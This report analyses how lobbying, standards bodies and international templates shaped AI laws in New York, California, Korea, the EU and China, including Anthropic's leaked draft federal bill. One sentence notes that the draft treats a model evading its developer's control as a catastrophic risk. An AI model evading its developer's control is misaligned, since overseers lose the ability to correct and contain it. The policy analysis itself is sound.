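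The EU has also taken ideas from elsewhere. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act said the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI directly inspired some sections of the Act. Uuk reported that in November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact and was raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A pact would let the EU seek common rules through negotiation, without waiting for other countries to copy its Act.

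## What lobbying changed in the texts

Lobbying is any attempt to persuade officials to write, change or drop a rule. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups lobby through letters, meetings, draft clauses and sometimes election spending. Lobbying can make AI laws more alike or weaker, and in New York it probably helped do both.

### Comparing drafts with requests

The best way to check whether lobbying changed a text is to compare the version before the request, the written request, and the version after it. If a trade association asks a ministry to delete a clause and the next draft omits it, the result matches the request.

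A match between a lobbying request and a change in the text doesn't prove that the request caused the change, because officials may have already planned it or heard the same request from others. Dates can rule out some claims of influence, since a request can't have caused a decision that officials had already announced.

The requests that officials refused are also evidence of how much influence lobbyists had. If a trade association asks for ten changes and gets two, someone who looks only at those two could conclude that the association wrote the law, even though officials rejected most of what it wanted. The same applies to campaign groups.

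### How New York's RAISE Act came to follow California's law

The RAISE Act had already been narrowed when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, had set out four aims in a memo: developers should have a safety plan, have outsiders review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Amendments before the vote removed the outside review and the whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office said state labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower clause did.

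A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes negotiated changes, called chapter amendments. In December 2025 Governor Hochul used this power to propose replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with California's SB 53, almost word for word. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* (Lapowsky) cites two people who had seen her edits. Legislators refused at first, then accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some of their own provisions back in, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026.

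| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's reported proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on training compute | Those with revenue above $500 million | As proposed |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
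| Reports before harm occurs | Required if evidence shows a greater risk | Generally not required | Generally not required |
| Distilled models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Safety framework | A detailed safety protocol | How the developer "approaches" risks | "In detail", how it "handles" them |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

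Legislators also secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. Their biggest loss was the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models.

The shared wording shows that the text came from California, but it is harder to show who persuaded Hochul to use it. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. That same week, it launched an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had scared the governor. But Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000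 for Hochul's campaign, and her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

None of this evidence is a written request for California's wording, and the industry does not seem to have gotten exactly what it wanted. Tech:NYC, the local technology trade group, had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, according to Lapowsky's sources. The governor's proposal did not reflect those preferences.

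Industry pressure therefore probably explains why Hochul wanted a lighter law better than it explains why she chose California's text. Federal politics may explain that choice. President Trump was about to sign his order against state AI laws, and opponents were attacking the RAISE Act as part of a "patchwork". Copying California answered that complaint. Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark", and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed having similar laws in two large states, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The companies' support does not show that they had asked for this outcome.

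### California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first frontier AI bill was partly a product of lobbying. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with several outside sponsors, which in California means groups that promote a bill and often help draft it. They included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year.

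Anthropic's lobbying is one of the clearest examples of a company changing an AI bill. In a July 2024 letter, it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Amendments in August did both, at least in part, and Wiener said publicly that they addressed Anthropic's core concerns. This is strong evidence of influence because the changes matched a written request and a decision-maker named the company. After the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

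OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It left out the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and audits. The differences between the two texts therefore match the companies' objections better than they match the governor's stated reason.

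Another explanation is the expert group that Newsom convened, whose June 2025 report favoured the transparency that became the core of SB 53. However, the report also recommended independent assessment of risks, as MultiState notes, and legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 that September. According to Route Fifty, the bill changed significantly at the request of powerful developers.

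Companies didn't get everything they asked for in SB 53 either. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety-testing agreement with the federal government. The final act lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it gives no credit for signing the European code. Anthropic and safety groups including Encode endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, while several trade associations opposed it.

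### Korea's refusals and its pause on fines

Korea has some of the best records for this kind of comparison because two trade associations published detailed requests while the ministry was still drafting the decree under the AI Basic Act. In October 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group in Washington, sent the ministry rewrites of several articles with deletions and additions marked (CCIA, 2025). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, filed its second set of comments on 22 December, the last day of the consultation (BSA, 2025).

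The final decree's article numbers are mostly one higher than the draft's, so the two versions have to be compared by subject.

| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend enforcement for at least six months, preferably a year | CCIA | Partly granted: a pause of at least a year on fines and most investigations |
| Suspend the duties themselves | BSA | Refused |
| Abandon the compute threshold | CCIA and BSA | Refused; it stayed at 10^26 |
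| Put all three conditions for the largest systems into the decree | CCIA | Apparently granted |
| Stop requiring companies to post their risk measures publicly, or narrow the duty | CCIA | Refused; companies can withhold trade secrets |
| Restore an earlier, looser rule on machine-readable labels | BSA | Refused |
| Count only Korean revenue when deciding which foreign companies need a local agent | BSA | Refused; a test based on total revenue remains |

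CCIA probably did not bring about the pause on fines, though it looks like the group's biggest success. On 8 September, weeks before CCIA wrote, the ministry had already announced a guidance period before fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. ITIF also recommended a grace period that month. CCIA could at most have influenced the length, which the ministry set in November at a year or more.

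BSA argued that a pause on fines wasn't enough, because officials could still demand documents, inspect offices and order changes. Two days later the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Yet besides fines, the terms announced for January also paused investigations and corrective orders, except in rare cases such as deaths or human rights violations (Shin & Kim, 2026). BSA thus got much of the practical relief it wanted without a suspension of the duties. The case that BSA caused this is weaker, though, because its own submission quotes an earlier paper in which the ministry had already said the pause would have practically the same effect as suspending the rules.

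One provision became stricter after the industry commented. The September draft let companies label AI output in a form that either people or machines could read. The November draft added that a company using only a machine-readable mark must also tell users at least once that AI made the content. BSA compared the two versions and unsuccessfully asked for the September wording to be restored.

Both associations appealed to international consistency, but mainly where it would lighten the rules. BSA wanted Korea to adopt the EU's exemption for minor edits and its allowance for what is technically feasible. It also wanted a procedure like the EU's for developers to show that a large model isn't dangerous. But it asked Korea to move away from compute thresholds, which the EU also uses. CCIA argued that the threshold would cover American companies but not DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model trained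 with less compute, and that this could breach Korea's trade commitments. The ministry left the threshold unchanged.

Critics who wanted stricter rules had no more success. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported a backlash over the draft decree's limited scope, neglect of human rights risks and delayed penalties. The ministry still delayed the penalties and finalised the decree with only minor amendments.

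In South Korea, industry's comments may have had more effect on guidance than on the AI Act's enforcement decree. The ministry said it would reflect as many of the main comments as possible in later notices and guidelines, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). The transparency guidelines changed the most, as Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* explains. They now state clearly that mere users have no labelling duty, and they allow more flexible labels for content that stays inside a service. CCIA had asked the government to distinguish more clearly between businesses and users. A comparison limited to binding texts would miss these changes.

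The decree also contains a change that neither association requested. The November draft required a foreign company to appoint a local agent if officials had asked it for information after an AI incident. The final version narrows this condition to companies that have been fined for disobeying an order. Somebody else may have asked for the change, or officials may have improved the draft themselves.

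### What companies asked of the EU

OpenAI got one point it had lobbied for in the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models, but it also faced new duties. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022 and later obtained by *Time* magazine, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Some drafts at the time would have treated such systems as high-risk by default. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not, but it gave developers of foundation models separate duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against placing the regulatory burden on developers of general-purpose models, so the result can't be credited to OpenAI alone.

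In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the EU AI Act's planned binding rules for general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral had argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models. The final act kept binding duties and fines, but exempted open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation requirements.

Changes to the Code of Practice are harder to attribute to lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had special workshops with the experts drafting the code. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made this assessment optional, despite protests from civil society groups, and the risk isn't one of the four compulsory ones in the final code. Developers had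 often complained that the drafts went further than the Act, but such a general complaint is weak evidence that lobbying caused this particular change. The drafters also refused to drop outside evaluation, which companies had opposed too.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a postponement of the high-risk duties. The final law delays those duties by less than the two years requested. The duties for general-purpose models started on time.

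The companies got part of what they wanted, but several governments had also called for a delay, and the technical standards were late regardless of the lobbying. Civil society groups and the EU's data-protection authorities also got part of what they wanted. They objected when the Commission proposed that companies claiming an exemption from the high-risk rules should no longer have to register their systems, and the final law kept registration in a shorter form.

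### The bill Anthropic wrote

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The company confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

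Anthropic's draft bill borrows California's casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk but is less strict. California uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and manage, while the draft uses them to limit when the government can block a model. The danger would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026), a federal judge would make the final decision, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

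Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to block than it is now. That claim is debatable, because no federal statute gives an agency a general power to block AI models. Hashim also worries, more persuasively, that a weak federal law could prevent a stronger one later.

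Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic hoped would pass. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answered that a company circulating a bill is in effect stating what it would accept. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October the company had promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws and admitted that it was not precise enough. In December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

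The draft clearly shows what Anthropic asked for, but there is no later federal law to compare it with. The critics' effect is easier to trace, since within days of their complaints the company promised to change the draft. So far it has only promised these changes, and they apply to a lobbying document rather than a law.

### More alike, weaker or unchanged

Lobbying is most likely to have made laws more alike in the United States, where companies openly wanted the states' laws to match. New York adopted California's weaker text, which brought the two states' laws closer together but removed New York's ban on dangerous releases. Matching laws don't have to be weaker, though. Illinois built on both laws and added the audits that safety advocates had failed to get in California and New York.

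In Korea and the EU, companies had more success changing dates and penalties than changing which models are regulated. Korea paused its fines but kept its compute threshold, and the EU delayed its duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. Officials can grant extra time without admitting that a rule is wrong. A delay can also end without new legislation, whereas New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases and would need a new law to restore it.

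Lobbying had little visible effect on the choice of 10^26 as a threshold. The figure remained in use after Newsom's veto and objections from two trade associations in Korea. Those associations wanted Korea to accept compliance with foreign rules and recognised technical standards instead, which would align national rules through shared methods rather than copied statutes.

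## Standards bodies and international templates

Two laws can share text because both drew on a third source, even if neither legislature consulted the other's law. Legislators can copy wording that an international organisation has already agreed, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system. A law can also refer to a technical standard, a published document that sets out how to do something, and give a legal benefit to companies that follow it. Copied wording stays in a statute until the legislature changes it, but the details of a standard stay outside the statute, and the body that wrote the standard can revise them.

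### The OECD definition of an AI system

The OECD published its first definition of an AI system with its 2019 principles and reworded it in November 2023. The new version no longer required people to have defined the system's objectives. It also described AI systems as inferring how to produce their outputs, and added "content" to the list of outputs, which made the definition fit generative AI.

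| Text | Objectives | Outputs listed | What the outputs influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual environments" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual environments" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as OECD, 2023 | "physical or virtual environments" |
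| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as OECD, 2023 | "physical or virtual environments" |
| California, SB 53, 2025 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | None | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Korea, AI Basic Act, 2024 (in translation) | Given objectives | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real and virtual environments |

The Council of Europe convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its definition of an AI system is almost identical to the OECD's.

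California's SB 53 combines at least two templates in its definition of an AI "model". It uses the OECD's wording for an AI system but begins with "an engineered or machine-based system", a phrase that isn't in either OECD version. The phrase appears in the 2023 risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, which adapted it from the OECD and an international standard on AI terms.

Korea departs further from the OECD. It first defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language, a definition with no OECD equivalent. Its separate definition of an AI *system* is much closer to the OECD's, but it combines the 2019 version's list of outputs with the 2023 version's ideas of inference and adaptiveness.

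Matches this close are strong evidence of a common source, but some of the wording appeared in EU drafts before the OECD adopted it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed "content" as an output, and the European Parliament's text of June 2023 contained "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD adopted both in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their political agreement. The two groups of drafters probably influenced each other.

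Laws that define AI in similar terms can still require different things. The AI Act, the convention and SB 53 define AI in nearly the same words, but the Act bans certain uses, while SB 53 mainly requires a few large developers to publish documents. According to Schwab and colleagues, eight of the jurisdictions they mapped had negotiated or signed the convention, but none took on a duty aimed at general-purpose AI as a result, because the convention covers AI in general.

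Few developing countries helped write the convention. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations. Five of them were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

### How a standard gains legal effect in the EU

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems. For instance, it requires them to be accurate but does not specify how to measure accuracy.

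In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how standards are written. The Commission first asks a recognised standards organisation to write a standard. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but don't write the drafts or vote. Once a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it in a public enquiry.

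The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies can comply in another way, but they have to prove it themselves.

JTC 21 missed its first deadline, April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably finish in 2026. A new request moved the deadline to August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the committee, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

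CEN and CENELEC then shortened the process. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the final formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported criticism that shorter steps and a smaller drafting group weaken consensus. With this change, a standard could also give companies legal protection before the committee has dealt with a flaw raised during the enquiry.

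### The first AI standard and the gaps around it

EN 18286, the first standard to support the AI Act, covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 covers only part of the Act's requirements. If a company follows it when making a tool that ranks job applicants, the law will presume that the company's quality management complies once the high-risk duties apply. The company will still have to show that it checked its training data for bias and that the tool is accurate enough. The standard on risk management was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC put it out for enquiry.

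Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The first figure overstates the committee's progress, because the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

Delays to the standards helped persuade the EU to postpone its high-risk duties. *Patchwork vs Framework*, Bowen and Lölfing's comparison of American and European rules, explains that the Commission had proposed to tie the start of these duties to its decision that the standards were ready. Under that proposal, the dates now in the law were the latest the duties could start. Negotiators kept the dates but dropped the link to the standards, so the first of these duties are due in December 2027 regardless of when the standards arrive.

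No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, and the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice as evidence of compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. Schwab and colleagues note that the Digital Omnibus also deleted the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU. Companies therefore have the least settled technical guidance for the most capable models.

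### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 in American state law

American states have no equivalent of the EU's harmonised standards, so some give companies credit for following existing documents. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023 by NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. Another is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year on how an organisation should manage its AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. Companies can pay an outside body to certify that they follow it.

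| Jurisdiction | Which standard counts | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Harmonised standards in the Official Journal | A presumption that it meets the requirements they cover |
| Colorado, 2024 act | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | A defence, if it also found and corrected the violation |
| Texas, in force since January 2026 | NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework | A defence, if its own internal review found the violation |
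| California, SB 53 | None by name | Neither; large developers must describe how they use national and international standards |
| China | National standards | Compliance, if the standard is mandatory; otherwise mainly an easier official review |

A presumption of compliance helps a company more than a defence does. In the EU, an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to rebut the presumption. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the company had to prove that it followed the framework, and the defence applied only if it had also corrected the violation. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature voted to replace that act from January 2027 with a narrower one that omits the original duty of care, so companies will have much less to defend themselves against.

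Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 could support a defence in Colorado, but it creates no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission considered whether the standard could satisfy the Act's rules on quality management and decided that it couldn't, because the two texts understand "risk" differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, normally on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risk well in ISO's sense by insuring itself against lawsuits from rejected job applicants, but the insurance would do nothing for the applicants.

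Both documents also mostly describe how a company should organise its work, not what results its AI must achieve. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates standards from the test procedures, measuring tools and certification needed to apply them. It notes that a law can require a fairness assessment without specifying a method or benchmark. Two companies could follow the same management standard, measure bias differently and reach opposite conclusions about similar tools.

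State laws that refer to the latest version of NIST's framework have another weakness, because NIST, a federal agency, can change what they mean by revising it. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. State legislators have no vote on such revisions. The EU has more control, because it cites a particular edition. If CEN and CENELEC revise EN 18286, the new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

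### China's national standards

Under China's standardisation law, companies must follow mandatory national standards, while recommended ones are voluntary unless another rule or an official decision requires them. The labelling standard that took effect in September 2025 is mandatory, so companies cannot substitute a labelling method of their own. In the EU, an AI company can use a different technique from the one in a harmonised standard and try to prove that it works equally well.

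Companies can also have strong reasons to follow standards that are only recommended. In China, a committee issued a document in 2024 that set pass marks for generative AI services, and a recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Companies that ignore the standard risk problems when they file their service with the internet regulator, so it probably works much like a binding rule for services that need official clearance.

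Companies help to draft standards in both China and Europe. In China, state bodies direct the work programme and approve the results. The European Commission requests standards and decides which ones gain legal effect, but it can't dictate their technical content. Chinese AI standards therefore follow government policy more directly, and those on labelling and security are based mainly on Chinese regulation rather than an international template.

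### Who sits on the European committee

Standards committees are easy to overlook in a map of AI regulators. Schwab and colleagues recorded a public body only if one of the texts they mapped named it, and a committee can shape a rule without being named in it.

The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. By contrast, the European Commission says the committee's own survey, begun in March 2025, showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

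The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same people and use the same categories, because a 55% corporate share leaves at most 45% for all other groups. A likely explanation is that Corporate Europe Observatory counted some consultants as industry who describe themselves as independent. The two counts may also cover different people. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the committee doesn't publish its members' affiliations. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

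Corporate Europe Observatory argues that a few large companies dominate the work, and wants the committee to publish affiliations, minutes and consultants' clients. The Commission replies that the standards need industry's technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. It also rejects applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

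The Commission's argument justifies including companies but not keeping their names secret. Its stronger evidence against domination is who leads the work. SBS, which represents small businesses, chairs the group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Still, seats and chairs are only rough measures of influence, since a large company can pay several specialists to attend every meeting for years.

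The membership matters because some technical choices are also political. Those who write a standard on accuracy or bias have to decide how many errors are tolerable and which groups to compare. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* described these as broader discretionary choices about protecting fundamental rights. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the ombudsman found that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

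### International templates and binding law

The best test of an international template's legal effect is whether any binding provision cites it or reproduces its text. The OECD definition of an AI system clearly meets this test, but three newer projects do much less well.

Through the Hiroshima process, the G7 agreed in 2023 on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". Schwab and colleagues describe this as the first multilateral text to set its scope by what AI can do. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions belong to the group of countries that support the process. None of the main binding laws compared here appears to cite the code or reproduce a passage from it. Members of the European Parliament said it inspired parts of the AI Act, so it may have contributed ideas. But their statements are weaker evidence than shared wording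 would be, and EU legislators were already working on rules for foundation models before the G7 finished its code.

**The OECD's incident-reporting framework.** The OECD published a common format for incident reports in 2025 and intended it as a global benchmark. The framework uses the OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote alongside the legal definitions. The resemblance to the EU's definition of a serious incident is obvious:

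| Element | OECD, 2024 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "directly or indirectly leads to any of the following harms" | "directly or indirectly leads to any of the following" |
| Infrastructure | "disruption of the management and operation" | "disruption of the management or operation" |
| Rights | "intended to protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights" | "intended to protect fundamental rights" |

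The OECD probably borrowed the phrases on cause and infrastructure from the EU's draft. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained them three years before the OECD published its definition. The proposal also used "management and operation", as the OECD does, whereas the final Act uses "management or operation".

California and New York wrote their final definitions of an incident after the OECD wrote its own, and used quite different wording. No binding provision in this comparison appears to require the OECD's reporting format. A government could usefully adopt the format without changing its definition, since a common form would help even if countries disagreed about when a company had to fill it in.

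Governments launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024 to compare methods for testing advanced models. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and publish what they learn, but none of the binding laws compared here appears to cite its methods. Citation in law is a slightly unfair measure of the network, which produces technical findings rather than clauses that a legislature could copy. Its work could still enter law through a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, if the Commission requests one and the drafters adopt the network's methods.
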